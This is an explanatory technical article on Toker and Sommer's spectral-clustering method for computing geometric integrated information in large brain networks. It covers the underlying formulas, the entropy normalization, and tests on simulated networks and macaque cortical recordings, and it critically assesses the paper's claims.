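# Toker and Sommer's method for computing integrated information in large brain networks

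## What integrated information measures and why large networks defeat it

Integrated information measures how much information, usually in bits, a network as a whole carries from one moment to the next, beyond what its parts carry separately. The idea comes from research on consciousness, but it applies to any system of interacting parts, such as neurons, patches of cortex under electrodes, or coupled oscillators. If such a network is cut in two so that each side evolves from its own past alone, the information lost is the integrated information across that cut. The more the two sides influenced each other, the greater the loss.

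A network can be cut in many ways, and its integrated information is the value at the cut that disrupts it least. Trying every cut becomes impractical at about 20 nodes, while a brain recording may have a hundred channels or more. In *Information integration in large brain networks* (2019), Daniel Toker and Friedrich Sommer, neuroscientists at the University of California, Berkeley, avoided this exhaustive search by using spectral clustering, a fast method for splitting a graph into groups, to pick about two thousand candidate cuts. They computed integrated information across only those cuts. They applied the method to simulated networks of up to 300 nodes and to recordings from 125 electrodes on the cortex of each of two macaques.

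Toker and Sommer estimated one of several quantities called integrated information, but not the one that the best-known theory in the area identifies with consciousness.

### The theory's phi and the measures taken from recordings

Integrated information theory (IIT) is Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness, first published in 2004. It starts from properties that Tononi takes every experience to have, such as being a single whole, and derives what a physical system must be like to have experiences. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) gives the current version. In this version, a set of units is conscious if it has cause-effect power over itself that does not reduce to the power of its separate parts, and has more of this irreducible power than any overlapping set. According to the theory, an experience is identical to the structure of that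 power, and the total amount, phi, is the quantity of consciousness.

To compute IIT's own phi, one needs a table with the probability of every next state given every current state. The current states are set by intervention, meaning that an experimenter or a simulation puts the system into each possible state and observes what follows. The calculation treats all these states as equally likely beforehand, including those the system never enters when left alone. Computing phi this way requires full knowledge of the system's mechanism, which nobody has for a brain.

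The practical measures grew out of this difficulty. Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, pointed out that the phi of the time applied only to systems with discrete states and no memory beyond the present state, which are unusual in biology. They proposed two replacements that researchers could estimate from a recording, and other groups have since added more. Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, distinguish perturbational measures, which depend on everything the system could do, from observational measures, which depend on what it did during the recording. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, call these two kinds "causal" and "empirical".

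The two kinds can disagree about the same system. Suppose one neuron affects another only while a third is firing, and the third stays silent for the whole recording. Perturbing the system into every state would reveal the connection, but the recording would not show it. A recording can also suggest an influence that doesn't exist. If an unrecorded source drives one region slightly earlier than another, the first region's past will help to forecast the second region's present, although neither influences the other.

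It would therefore be a mistake to read an observational measure as a rough value of IIT's own phi. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, argue that such a measure should be called a "proxy", as gross domestic product is for a country's standard of living, rather than an "approximation". An approximation requires that both quantities be well defined and that the difference between them be bounded. They argue that phi is not well defined for a brain, because brain dynamics, as usually described, depend on earlier states as well as the present one. Toker and Sommer suggest that their method could directly test IIT, for example by tracking integrated information under anesthesia. If Barrett and colleagues are right, that claim is too strong, because a defender of IIT could always blame an unfavorable result on the proxy.

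### Geometric integrated information

Toker and Sommer estimate geometric integrated information, written $\Phi^G$, a measure from Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari's *A unified framework for information integration based on information geometry* (2015).

Let $X_t$ be the present state of the network, a list of numbers with one entry per node, and let $X_{t-\tau}$ be its state a time $\tau$ earlier. The lag $\tau$ might be 50 milliseconds. The full model $p$ is the joint probability distribution of past and present, with every dependence between them left in. Now cut the nodes into two groups. A disconnected model $q$ is any joint distribution that satisfies, for each group $i$,

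$$q(X_t^i \mid X_{t-\tau}) = q(X_t^i \mid X_{t-\tau}^i).$$

In words, once a group's own past is known, the other group's past adds nothing to the forecast of its present. Many distributions meet this condition, and the definition takes the one nearest to $p$. Nearness here means the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(p/q)$ over the states that $p$ generates. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it has a standard reading as the information lost by using $q$ in place of $p$. Hence

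$$\Phi^G = \min_q D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The condition on $q$ removes only influences that cross the cut over time, so the two groups may still fluctuate together at the same instant. An older measure, stochastic interaction, also removes those simultaneous correlations, and can therefore exceed the total information that the network's past carries about its present (their mutual information). $\Phi^G$ cannot exceed this total because it is the minimum divergence from $p$ over all models that satisfy the condition. In one such model, past and present are independent, and its divergence from $p$ is exactly the mutual information.

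The sum of the separate influences across the cut can also exceed this ceiling. Oizumi and colleagues give the example of two binary units. Each unit's next value is the exclusive-or of both units' current values (1 if they differ, 0 if they match). If the second unit's past is known, the first unit's past provides one bit of information about the second unit's present, and the same is true with the units swapped. The influences add up to two bits, but the whole system's past carries only one bit of information about its present.

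These bounds give some support to Toker and Sommer's claim that $\Phi^G$ is theoretically sound, but they don't settle whether it captures integration. Mediano and colleagues tested six measures on a network of two coupled nodes, making the noise entering the nodes more and more alike. Near the limit the nodes are copies of each other, so they think a good measure should fall toward zero. Three of the six did, but $\Phi^G$ did not change.

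For arbitrary distributions the minimization is very hard in large systems. For Gaussian signals it reduces to linear regression, and all the data that Toker and Sommer analyzed were approximately Gaussian. The full model becomes

$$X_t = A X_{t-\tau} + E,$$

where each entry of the matrix $A$ is the weight of one node's past in the forecast of another node's present (or its own), and $E$ is the residual, the part that the forecast misses. Writing $\Sigma$ for a covariance matrix, the weights and the residual covariance are

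$$A = \Sigma_{X_t X_{t-\tau}} \, \Sigma_{X_{t-\tau} X_{t-\tau}}^{-1}, \qquad \Sigma_{EE} = \Sigma_{X_t X_t} - A \, \Sigma_{X_t X_{t-\tau}}^{T}.$$

Equation 6 in Toker and Sommer's published paper uses the covariance of the past, $\Sigma_{X_{t-\tau} X_{t-\tau}}$, where it should use the covariance of the present. Kitazono and colleagues give the formula with the present covariance. The error makes little difference because the two matrices are equal for stationary data, meaning data whose statistics do not change over time, and in a long recording they are computed from nearly the same samples anyway.

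The disconnected model is another regression, $X_t = A' X_{t-\tau} + E'$, in which every weight that crosses the cut is zero. Its residuals are larger:

$$\Sigma_{E'E'} = \Sigma_{EE} + (A - A') \, \Sigma_{X_{t-\tau} X_{t-\tau}} (A - A')^{T}.$$

The divergence then simplifies to half the log ratio of two determinants,

$$\Phi^G = \tfrac{1}{2} \log_2 \frac{|\Sigma_{E'E'}|}{|\Sigma_{EE}|}.$$

The determinant of a residual covariance matrix gives the size of the forecasting error across all nodes as a single number. $\Phi^G$ therefore reflects how much that error grows when each side of the cut is forecast without data from the other.

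Erasing the crossing weights from $A$ is not enough to produce $A'$, because the surviving weights change to compensate for the missing ones. The best surviving weights depend on the residual covariance, which in turn depends on the weights. No closed formula for the solution is known, so Toker and Sommer find it iteratively, with an optimization routine from a toolbox by Kitazono and Oizumi. Evaluating each cut therefore requires its own small optimization.

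### Two nodes, worked through

Take two nodes. At each step, each node takes 0.5 times the other's last value and adds fresh Gaussian noise of variance 1, independent of the other node's noise. With a lag of one step,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{EE} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad |\Sigma_{EE}| = 1.$$

Once the system has settled, each node's variance $v$ satisfies $v = 0.25v + 1$, so $v = 4/3$. The two nodes are uncorrelated at any single moment.

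Only one cut exists, the one between them. After it, each node has to forecast its next value from its own last value, which is useless for the purpose: the next value comes from the other node, and the two are uncorrelated. The best $A'$ is therefore zero everywhere, and the forecasting error of each node is its whole variance, 4/3. This gives $|\Sigma_{E'E'}| = 16/9$ and

$$\Phi^G = \tfrac{1}{2} \log_2 \tfrac{16}{9} = \log_2 \tfrac{4}{3} \approx 0.415 \text{ bits}.$$

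The mutual information between past and present is also 0.415 bits. All the information that the network's past carries about its present crosses the cut, so $\Phi^G$ is at its maximum. If each node instead copies half of its own last value, the variances are still 4/3 and the past still carries 0.415 bits about the present, but $\Phi^G$ is zero because neither node depends on the other.

### The choice of time lag

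The original pair also shows how much $\Phi^G$ depends on the lag $\tau$, even when the wiring stays the same. Over two steps a value travels to the other node and back, so at a lag of two each node's past predicts only its own present, with weight 0.25, and $\Phi^G$ is zero. At a lag of three each node's past predicts the other node's present, with weight 0.125, and $\Phi^G$ is about 0.023 bits.

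The definition doesn't specify which lag to use. Toker and Sommer used the lag that, on average, gave the highest integrated information for the system being studied. For the two nodes, that would be a lag of one. They chose this approach partly because, according to earlier work on IIT, the time scale that matters for perception and thought is the one at which integrated information peaks, though they are agnostic about that claim. They also note that researchers commonly choose lags this way for other time-delayed measures, such as transfer entropy, and that the procedure recovers the true delays between interacting systems.

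In the macaque recordings, the peak came at about 100 milliseconds, which roughly matches the time scale of conscious perception in humans. Toker and Sommer say this matches a prediction of IIT and call for more systematic work. The evidence is thin because it comes from two animals and an observational measure, while the theory's claim about time scales concerns its own phi.

### The weakest cut, and how many cuts there are

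The two-node network could be cut in only one way. Two such pairs, with no connection between them, have four nodes that can be divided into two groups in seven ways. Four of these cuts separate one node from the other three, which breaks one pair and loses 0.415 bits of information. Two cuts split the nodes evenly and break both pairs, which loses 0.83 bits. The remaining cut runs between the pairs and loses nothing.

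The last value is the right one for the network, since it is really two separate networks and integrates nothing as a whole. An average over the cuts would hide this. Toker and Sommer compare the rule to judging a chain by its weakest link, and Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, calls the minimizing division the "cruelest cut". Toker and Sommer's own name for it is the minimum information bipartition, or MIB, a bipartition being a division of all the nodes into two non-empty groups. (Strictly, they minimize a normalized version of $\Phi^G$ that favors balanced groups, and then report the plain value at the cut they find.)

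Toker and Sommer consider only divisions into two groups, because most of the literature does and because allowing more groups would take far more computation. Without normalization, this restriction doesn't change the minimum. As Kitazono and colleagues point out, dividing a system further only removes more influences and raises the loss, so the minimum always lies at a bipartition. With normalization that argument no longer holds, and a division into three or more groups could in principle have the lowest value.

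A network of $n$ nodes has $2^{n-1} - 1$ bipartitions, because each node goes to one of two sides, swapping the sides gives the same bipartition, and neither side can be empty. The number of ways to divide the nodes into any number of groups is the Bell number, which grows much faster with $n$.

| Nodes | Bipartitions | All partitions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 127 | 4,140 |
| 10 | 511 | 115,975 |
| 12 | 2,047 | 4,213,597 |
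| 20 | 524,287 | about $5 \times 10^{13}$ |
| 30 | 536,870,911 | about $8 \times 10^{23}$ |

For the 125 electrodes on each monkey's cortex there are about $2 \times 10^{37}$ bipartitions.

The number of bipartitions roughly doubles with each added node, so an exhaustive search over them grows exponentially, not "super-exponentially" as Toker and Sommer write. Tegmark uses the same word for the number of cuts, and it is also wrong there if the cuts are bipartitions. The Bell numbers, which count partitions into any number of parts, do grow faster than any exponential. When Kitazono and colleagues timed exhaustive searches over bipartitions for $\Phi^G$, their fitted curve rose by a factor of about 2.06 per node, which is consistent with exponential growth.

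Exponential growth alone makes the search impractical for large networks. On that curve, a search takes about an hour and a half for 20 nodes, three months for 30, and more than three centuries for 40. Extended to 125 nodes, the curve gives about $10^{29}$ years, while the universe is about $10^{10}$ years old. A computer a thousand times as fast would manage only about ten more nodes in the same time.

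## How the method finds a good cut without trying them all

In a large network, a practical method can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible cuts. Which cuts it should examine depends on the quantity the search minimizes, which for Toker and Sommer is not simply $\Phi^G$.

### Dividing by the smaller group's entropy

A search that minimized $\Phi^G$ alone would often split off a single node. In a 100-node network where every node influences every other about equally, isolating one node severs 99 ties, while splitting the network in half severs 2,500. The lopsided cut loses less information merely because it severs fewer ties. Toker and Sommer consider such cuts of little functional relevance, and Tegmark writes that taking the plain minimum over all cuts "makes no sense".

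Toker and Sommer took their remedy from the 2008 version of IIT, by David Balduzzi and Tononi. They divide the loss at each cut by a factor $K$, the entropy of whichever group has less of it:

$$K = \min\{H(M^1),\, H(M^2)\}, \qquad H(M) = \tfrac{1}{2} \log_2 |2\pi e\, \Sigma_M|.$$

Here $M^1$ and $M^2$ are the two groups and $\Sigma_M$ is the covariance matrix of a group's signals. Entropy measures how unpredictable a group's activity is. It normally grows with the number of nodes, so $K$ is small for a lopsided cut and large for a balanced one. Mediano and colleagues explain that two groups cannot share more information than the smaller one's entropy, so a small group can share only a little, however strongly it is connected to the rest.

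The MIB is the cut with the lowest $\Phi^G / K$. Toker and Sommer report $\Phi^G$ for that cut without dividing by $K$, so the reported value is not necessarily the smallest loss over all cuts, and a lopsided cut may lose less. The value can also jump when a connection strengthens smoothly, because the lowest ratio can pass from one cut to another with a quite different $\Phi^G$. Mediano and colleagues warn of such instabilities, and in their own simulations they avoided $K$ by comparing only cuts into equal halves. Large networks still have too many of these cuts to search. Mediano and colleagues put the computation needed to search them at the order of $n^2$, but Tegmark's count shows that it grows exponentially. At 16 nodes, 6,435 of the 32,767 bipartitions are equal halves.

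### When the entropy is negative

Kitazono and colleagues did not use this normalization because the entropy of a continuous signal can be negative. Balduzzi and Tononi worked with discrete units, whose entropy is never negative. For a continuous signal, the entropy formula gives the logarithm of the signal's spread relative to the unit of measurement, and a large enough unit makes that logarithm negative.

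In the two-node network from the previous section, each node has variance 4/3, so $K = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e \cdot 4/3)$, or about 2.25 bits. Measuring the same signals in units ten times larger, such as centimeters instead of millimeters, shrinks the variances by a factor of 100. $K$ then falls to about $-1.07$ bits, while $\Phi^G$ stays at 0.415 bits because it depends on a ratio of determinants that shrink by the same factor.

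With two nodes there is only one cut, so a negative $K$ can't change which cut the search picks. With the two unconnected pairs, it makes the search pick the wrong one. In the original units, the cut between the pairs has a normalized value of 0 and the other six cuts all have 0.18, so the search picks the right cut. In the larger units, the cut between the pairs still has a value of 0, but isolating one node now gives $-0.13$ and breaking both pairs gives $-0.39$. The search picks the lowest value, so it now ranks the cut between the pairs last, even though that cut loses no information, and picks one of the cuts that break both pairs, which lose the most.

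Toker and Sommer don't answer this objection, though they knew that such entropies can be negative and had faulted a different measure for that reason in *Moving Past the Minimum Information Partition* (2016). In practice, one can choose units small enough to make every entropy positive, and the search then behaves sensibly. But $K$ still depends on the units chosen. Making the unit ten times smaller adds 3.3 bits per node to a group's entropy, so in very small units dividing by $K$ comes close to dividing by the number of nodes in the smaller group. Rescaling every signal to a variance of 1 would give everyone the same units and leave $\Phi^G$ unchanged, but a large group of very strongly correlated signals can still have negative entropy.

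### The algorithm

The method has five steps.

1. Compute the correlation $r$ between every pair of signals.
2. Turn each correlation into the weight of an edge between two nodes, $w = \left(\frac{r+1}{2}\right)^{\beta}$, for ten values of $\beta$ spaced logarithmically from 1 to 10. This gives ten versions of the graph.
3. Thin out each version by deleting all edges below a cutoff. The cutoff runs from the 0th to the 99th percentile of the weights in steps of half a percentile.
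4. Split each resulting graph in two by spectral clustering.
5. Compute $\Phi^G / K$ across every cut obtained this way, keep the cut with the lowest value, and report $\Phi^G$ there.

The formula in step 2 maps a correlation of $-1$ to a weight of 0 and a correlation of 1 to a weight of 1. Raising $\beta$ shrinks the weights of weak edges much faster than those of strong ones. With $\beta = 1$, correlations of 0.8 and 0.1 become weights of 0.9 and 0.55. With $\beta = 10$, they become 0.35 and 0.0025. Nobody knows in advance which $\beta$ and cutoff will reveal the best cut in a given recording, so the method tries many combinations.

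Toker and Sommer count 2,189 candidate cuts per dataset, whether the network has 14 nodes or 300. (The paper describes ten exponents and 199 cutoffs, which would give 1,990 cuts. The published total is eleven times 199, so they probably ran one more series than the paper describes.) A network of 12 nodes has only 2,047 bipartitions, so an exhaustive search would check fewer cuts at that size. Each additional node roughly doubles the number of bipartitions and so halves the share that the method examines.

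Spectral clustering, in step 4, works on the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each node's total edge weight on the diagonal and the negatives of the edge weights everywhere else. Certain eigenvectors of this matrix give each node a number, with similar numbers for nodes joined by heavy edges. A standard grouping routine, k-means, then sorts the nodes into two groups by those numbers. Choosing the best of all two-way labelings would require another combinatorial search. Letting the numbers vary continuously replaces that search with an eigenvector computation, which is routine even for thousands of nodes. The resulting split is only approximately the best one.

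### The normalized cut

"Best" here refers to a quantity from graph theory, the normalized cut, for which Jianbo Shi and Jitendra Malik developed this form of spectral clustering in work on dividing images into regions. For a graph with node set $V$ split into groups $A$ and $B$,

$$\text{Ncut}(A,B) = \frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{assoc}(A,V)} + \frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{assoc}(B,V)}.$$

The numerator, $\text{cut}(A,B)$, is the total weight of the edges between the groups. The denominator, $\text{assoc}(A,V)$, adds up the edge weights of every node in $A$, including edges that leave the group and edges that stay inside it. If $A$ is a single node, all its edges cross the cut, so the first fraction equals 1, however weak those edges are. The sum of the two fractions is low only if most of each group's edge weight is inside the group.

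For example, a network might have four nodes in two pairs, with a correlation of 0.8 within each pair and 0.1 between nodes of different pairs. At $\beta = 1$, edges within pairs weigh 0.9 and edges between pairs weigh 0.55. The cut between the pairs crosses four edges of 0.55, for a total of 2.2. Each node's edges, excluding its link to itself, add up to 2.0, so each pair's add up to 4.0, and the normalized cut is $2.2/4 + 2.2/4 = 1.1$. Isolating one node crosses edges worth only 2.0, so a search for the lowest total weight would choose that cut, which is the mistake normalization is meant to prevent. The normalized cut for isolating one node is $2/2 + 2/6 = 1.33$, so the method prefers the cut between the pairs.

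| Cut | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Between the pairs | 1.1 | 0.029 |
| One node against three | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Through both pairs | 1.45 | 1.99 |

The cut between the pairs scores best at both exponents, by a small margin at 1 and a very large one at 10. A cutoff can replace a high exponent. At $\beta = 1$, any cutoff between 0.55 and 0.9 deletes all four edges between the pairs and leaves two separate pieces.

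Toker and Sommer had two reasons to expect the normalized cut to lead them to the MIB. First, the normalized cut and the measure that the MIB minimizes both divide the strength of the connections across the cut by a term that penalizes small groups. Second, neuroscientists already cluster correlation matrices to split the brain into functional subnetworks, and the boundaries between these subnetworks are a natural place to look for weak information flow.

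The two functions can still disagree. Their denominators respond similarly to a group's size but oppositely to correlations inside it, because strong correlations raise the group's edge weight and lower its entropy. Reversing the polarity of one signal leaves $\Phi^G$ and $K$ unchanged, but turns a correlation of 0.8 into $-0.8$ and an edge of 0.9 into one of 0.1. Most important, the correlations compare signals at the same instant, whereas $\Phi^G$ measures influence over time and is designed not to count simultaneous correlations.

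In an extreme case, 100 nodes form two separate rings of 50, and each node takes half of its predecessor's last value plus fresh independent noise. Only the cut between the rings loses no information. But as in the two-node network, no two nodes are correlated at any single moment. All edges of the graph therefore have the same weight, apart from sampling error, and give spectral clustering no information for finding that cut.

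Toker and Sommer say they know of no analytic guarantee that the MIB is among the 2,189 candidates, and the rings show that no general guarantee is possible. They present the work as a numerical experiment. The rings are contrived, and in a brain recording, regions that influence each other usually have correlated activity too. Whether those correlations are informative enough has to be tested.

Step 5 limits the damage because clustering only produces the candidate cuts, and the method then chooses the one with the lowest $\Phi^G / K$. If the MIB is not among the candidates, the normalized value will be either too high or equal to the true minimum. But Toker and Sommer report $\Phi^G$ without dividing by $K$, and this value can be higher or lower than the one at the MIB because the two cuts can differ in $K$.

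### Earlier graph methods

Tegmark had already proposed finding the cut from a graph. His method starts with the regression matrix $A$, sets all entries below a threshold to zero, and adjusts the threshold until the largest connected piece of the graph contains about half the nodes. The cut separates that piece from the rest. Tegmark found that the procedure sometimes works better on the covariance matrix, and he recommends trying both matrices and keeping the cut with the smaller loss.

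Because $A$ describes influence over time, the first version would separate the two rings immediately. Its weakness is that one strong link between two otherwise separate halves keeps them connected until the threshold exceeds that link's strength, and by then the halves may have split into smaller pieces. One link among hundreds has very little effect on a normalized cut. A user could also cluster $A$ in addition to the correlations, which would add candidates to the list.

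In 2016, Toker and Sommer also proposed clustering a correlation matrix, but they offered the resulting partition as a replacement for the MIB, which they called artificial because the brain's functional subnetworks are unlikely to divide the brain exactly in half. They kept only the stronger, statistically significant correlations as edges, all of equal weight, and looked for the division with the highest modularity, meaning the most edges inside groups relative to chance. They used the Louvain method, which moves nodes between small groups as long as modularity rises, then treats each group as a single node and repeats. The result, the maximum modularity partition, can have any number of groups. In 2019 they instead described this earlier work as a proposal for finding the MIB quickly.

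Replacing the MIB with the most modular division means that integration is no longer measured at the system's weakest link. Suppose there are two unconnected networks, each with two modules that exchange information. The most modular division may well have four groups, and the loss across it is positive even though the system as a whole integrates nothing. By 2019 Toker and Sommer had returned to the MIB. They tried the Louvain method again as a way to find it, and also tried the weighted stochastic block model, another technique for detecting communities in graphs. Both gave weaker results than spectral clustering.

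### Searching with the measure itself

Kitazono and colleagues point out that a graph measure may differ considerably from $\Phi$ in some cases. The two search methods they tested use no graph and are guided only by the loss at each cut.

Queyranne's algorithm relies on a property called submodularity. Let $f$ assign a number to every group of nodes. It is submodular if, for any group $S$ contained in a larger group $T$ and any node $u$ outside $T$,

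$$f(S \cup \{u\}) - f(S) \;\ge\; f(T \cup \{u\}) - f(T).$$

Submodularity is a form of diminishing returns in which a new node adds at least as much to a small group as to a larger group containing it. Entropy is submodular because the more signals are already known, the less uncertainty another signal adds. Hidaka and Oizumi (2017) used this to prove that the mutual information between the two sides of a cut is also submodular, in *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss*.

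For such a function, the algorithm finds the exact minimum without trying every cut. It starts from any node and adds the others one at a time, always choosing the node that shares the most information with those already added. If the last two nodes added are $t$ and $u$, in that order, a theorem guarantees that no cut separating them loses less than the cut that isolates $u$. So either that cut is the best of all, or the best cut keeps $t$ and $u$ together. The algorithm records the cut, merges the two nodes into one, and repeats the process on the smaller network. After $n - 1$ rounds, the best of the $n - 1$ recorded cuts is the minimum. The number of function evaluations grows as $n^3$. Kitazono and colleagues needed 2,679 at 20 nodes and 41,699 at 50.

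$\Phi^G$ is not submodular, so Queyranne's algorithm is not guaranteed to find the cut that minimizes it. Kitazono and colleagues tried the algorithm anyway, reasoning that $\Phi^G$ is closely related to mutual information, and in their tests it nearly always found the unnormalized minimum. Dividing by $K$ destroys submodularity even for mutual information, so the guarantee doesn't cover the normalized versions of either measure. Toker and Sommer accept that the algorithm is a good choice for finding the unnormalized minimum.

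Replica exchange Monte Carlo makes no assumption about the shape of the function. It walks randomly through the cuts, proposing at each step to move one randomly chosen node to the other side. It accepts any move that lowers the loss, and it accepts a move that raises the loss with a probability that falls as the increase grows. A setting called temperature controls how steeply that probability falls. At a low temperature the walk gets stuck in the nearest local minimum, while at a high temperature it explores widely without settling. Kitazono and colleagues ran six walks at different temperatures and regularly let walks at neighboring temperatures swap their current cuts, so that a low-temperature walk could escape a poor local minimum and refine a cut that a higher-temperature walk had found.

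It is hard to tell during a search whether the walks have already reached their final answer. In Toker and Sommer's 20-node tests with $\Phi^G$, they typically reached it within about a thousand evaluations, but took more than a hundred thousand to satisfy the stopping rule, which compares the first and second halves of each walk. Toker and Sommer's public toolbox includes both of these methods alongside spectral clustering, so users can run all three on the same recording.

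## How well it worked in simulations and monkey brains

An exhaustive search is still possible in a network of 14 or 16 nodes, so Toker and Sommer could check directly whether spectral clustering finds the MIB. For larger networks, they needed indirect checks, which are harder to interpret.

### Small simulated networks

Toker and Sommer generated 50 networks of 14 nodes and 50 of 16. As in brains, the nodes formed modules with many links between them, and a few nodes had far more connections than the rest. Each node was a noisy Rössler oscillator, a simple system of three equations. Weakly coupled oscillators of this kind produce approximately Gaussian signals, which the formula for $\Phi^G$ requires. Each simulation ran for 25,000 time points.

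The "ground truth" in this test was the bipartition with the lowest $\Phi^G/K$, found by an exhaustive search on the same finite data. The test therefore evaluates only the search, not the accuracy of the estimates.

Spectral clustering found this cut in 95 of the 100 networks, whereas picking 2,189 different cuts at random would find it in about 17. The random cuts would include the best one 27% of the time in a 14-node network, which has 8,191 bipartitions, and 7% of the time in a 16-node network. The method was also accurate when the same networks generated autoregressive signals, in which each node's next value is a weighted sum of current values plus noise.

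### Large networks cut in half

For larger networks, Toker and Sommer created test cases where they knew the correct cut in advance. They made 40 networks at each of six sizes, from 50 to 300 nodes, removed every connection between two halves, and simulated 100,000 time points. With unlimited data, the loss across the cut between those halves would be exactly zero.

At every size, the normalized value at the cut the method found was on average within 0.001 of the value at the true cut. The cut itself was often wrong in the larger networks. Toker and Sommer compared cuts using the Rand Index, the share of node pairs that two partitions treat alike, as together or apart. They describe 0 as maximum dissimilarity, but two bipartitions of a large network cannot score anywhere near 0. If $d$ of the $n$ nodes are on the wrong side, the two cuts disagree only about pairs with one misplaced node and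 one correctly placed node, so

$$\text{Rand Index} = 1 - \frac{2d(n-d)}{n(n-1)}.$$

The score is lowest, at about 0.5, when half the nodes are misplaced. Two unrelated balanced cuts also score about 0.5, so the useful range is from 0.5 to 1. Toker and Sommer counted how many networks scored above 0.8, which allows for about 11% of nodes being misplaced.

| Nodes | Networks above 0.8 (of 40) | Most misplaced nodes allowed |
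|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37 | 5 |
| 100 | 39 | 11 |
| 150 | 29 | 16 |
| 200 | 21 | 22 |
| 250 | 18 | 28 |
| 300 | 10 | 33 |

At 300 nodes, the method put at least 34 nodes on the wrong side in 30 of the 40 networks. Toker and Sommer suggest that large networks sometimes have several cuts across which little or no information flows, which would explain how a wrong cut can give nearly the right value for integrated information. These errors are a serious problem for a researcher who wants to know where a brain divides, but a minor one if only the amount of integrated information matters.

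An error of 0.001 is also larger when expressed in bits, because it is measured after dividing $\Phi^G$ by $K$, which grows with the network. If each of 150 nodes in a half contributes 2 bits of entropy, $K$ can reach 300 bits, and a normalized error of 0.001 then corresponds to about 0.3 bits of $\Phi^G$.

Finite data add a separate upward error, because a regression always fits some chance relationships across the cut. Under standard likelihood theory, the average excess for a balanced cut is about $n^2/4N$ nats, where $n$ is the number of nodes and $N$ the number of independent samples. With 100,000 samples, that is 0.01 bits for 50 nodes and 0.3 bits for 300. Toker and Sommer extrapolated their estimates to unlimited data and got values significantly closer to zero.

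These networks are an easy case because nothing connects the halves, so any correlation between them is accidental. In a brain, connections cross every balanced cut. The method's failures at 200 nodes and above therefore matter more than its successes at 50 and 100. But the failures depended on the type of signal, and the method was nearly perfect with autoregressive signals from the same severed networks. One possible reason for the difference is that the oscillators all had similar frequencies, so unconnected ones could stay in step by chance for long stretches.

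### Recordings from two macaques

The real data came from two monkeys, Chibi and George, who were awake and resting. Each had 128 electrodes on the left cortex, and Toker and Sommer discarded three per animal because of artifacts. They used the first 50 seconds of each recording.

To compare the method with an exhaustive search, Toker and Sommer grouped each monkey's 125 electrodes into 112 overlapping sets of 14. Spectral clustering found the exact MIB in 46 of Chibi's sets and 67 of George's. Trying 2,189 different random cuts per set would have found it in about 30, so the method's advantage over chance was much smaller than in the simulations, especially for Chibi.

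The mean Rand Index was 0.79 for Chibi and 0.87 for George, but these averages include exact matches, which score 1, so the sets that the method got wrong must have averaged about 0.64 and 0.68. With 14 electrodes, a score of 0.64 corresponds to three electrodes on the wrong side. The normalized values were again close to the true minimum, with mean differences of 0.0001 and 0.0002.

The 112 sets also provide less evidence than 112 separate sets would, because they overlap. A list of 125 electrodes has exactly 112 runs of 14 in a row, so the sets were probably those runs, each sharing 13 electrodes with the next. At most eight sets of 14 could have no electrodes in common.

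Nobody knows the MIB of all 125 electrodes, so Toker and Sommer compared their result with replica exchange Monte Carlo, the random search described in the previous section, which they set to minimize $\Phi^G/K$. They stopped it after ten days, before it had converged, and took the best cut from each of its six parallel walks. For George, spectral clustering found a lower value than all six. For Chibi, it found a lower value than four, while the other two were lower than spectral clustering by 0.0002. Spectral clustering did about as well as a much slower search, or better, but because that search had not converged, the comparison doesn't show that either method found the minimum.

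In both monkeys, spectral clustering split the cortex between sensory areas at the back and association areas at the front, though only approximately in George. Toker and Sommer present this cut as the cortex's informational weakest link. That is doubtful for Chibi, whose cortex has at least three very different cuts of almost equal value. Two of them, found by the Monte Carlo method, have slightly lower values than the front-back cut. These two had a Rand Index of 0.5 with each other, and of 0.5 and 0.55 with the front-back cut. With 125 electrodes, 0.5 is about as low as the Rand Index between two bipartitions can be.

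The agreement between the animals is some evidence that the split is real, though the method may favor splits into contiguous regions. Neighboring electrodes pick up overlapping activity, so clustering their correlations tends to group them together.

Toker and Sommer also conclude that activity at the front and back "evolved largely independently over time". Finding the MIB doesn't show this, because the MIB is the cut with the lowest normalized loss, and that loss may not be low. Their own control is evidence against the conclusion. For each monkey, they made 100 surrogate datasets using a standard procedure that randomizes each signal's timing but keeps its distribution of values and roughly its frequency content. The real recordings had significantly higher normalized integrated information than the surrogates, so some information does cross the cut.

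### Two opposite results for Queyranne's algorithm

Kitazono and colleagues tested Queyranne's algorithm with $\Phi^G$. It found the right cut in 97 to 100% of simulated 14-node networks, depending on the type of network, and in all 100 random sets of 14 signals from Chibi's cortex. But when Toker and Sommer ran the same algorithm on their own small networks, it found the right cut in 3 of 100. On their electrode sets, it succeeded in 18 of 112 for Chibi and 22 of 112 for George.

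Kitazono and colleagues looked for the cut with the lowest $\Phi^G$, which usually isolates a single node. Toker and Sommer looked for the cut with the lowest $\Phi^G/K$, which isolated a node in only 1 of their 100 small networks and 39 of the 224 electrode sets from the monkeys. When they gave Queyranne's algorithm this normalized measure, it still isolated a node in 49 of the networks and 145 of the electrode sets. In its few errors in Kitazono and colleagues' simulations, the algorithm also isolated one node, choosing a cut with the second- or third-lowest value when the true cut split the network in half.

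The groups also processed the monkey data differently. Kitazono and colleagues recorded differences between neighboring electrodes and used a lag of 10 milliseconds, whereas Toker and Sommer subtracted the average of all electrodes and used a lag of about 100 milliseconds. But normalization is the most likely explanation, because it destroys submodularity, and Kitazono and colleagues had warned that the algorithm might then fail.

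So the comparison doesn't show that spectral clustering is the better search in general. It favors balanced cuts and would probably do badly at finding the plain minimum. The choice of method depends on which cut one wants to find, and researchers haven't settled that question outside these two papers either. *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (Griffith, 2026) describes IIT 4.0 as selecting the partition by a normalized value and reporting the unnormalized one, as Toker and Sommer do. Griffith's own measures of integration use the unnormalized minimum when the paper compares them with IIT 4.0 on three-node networks.

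### Run time

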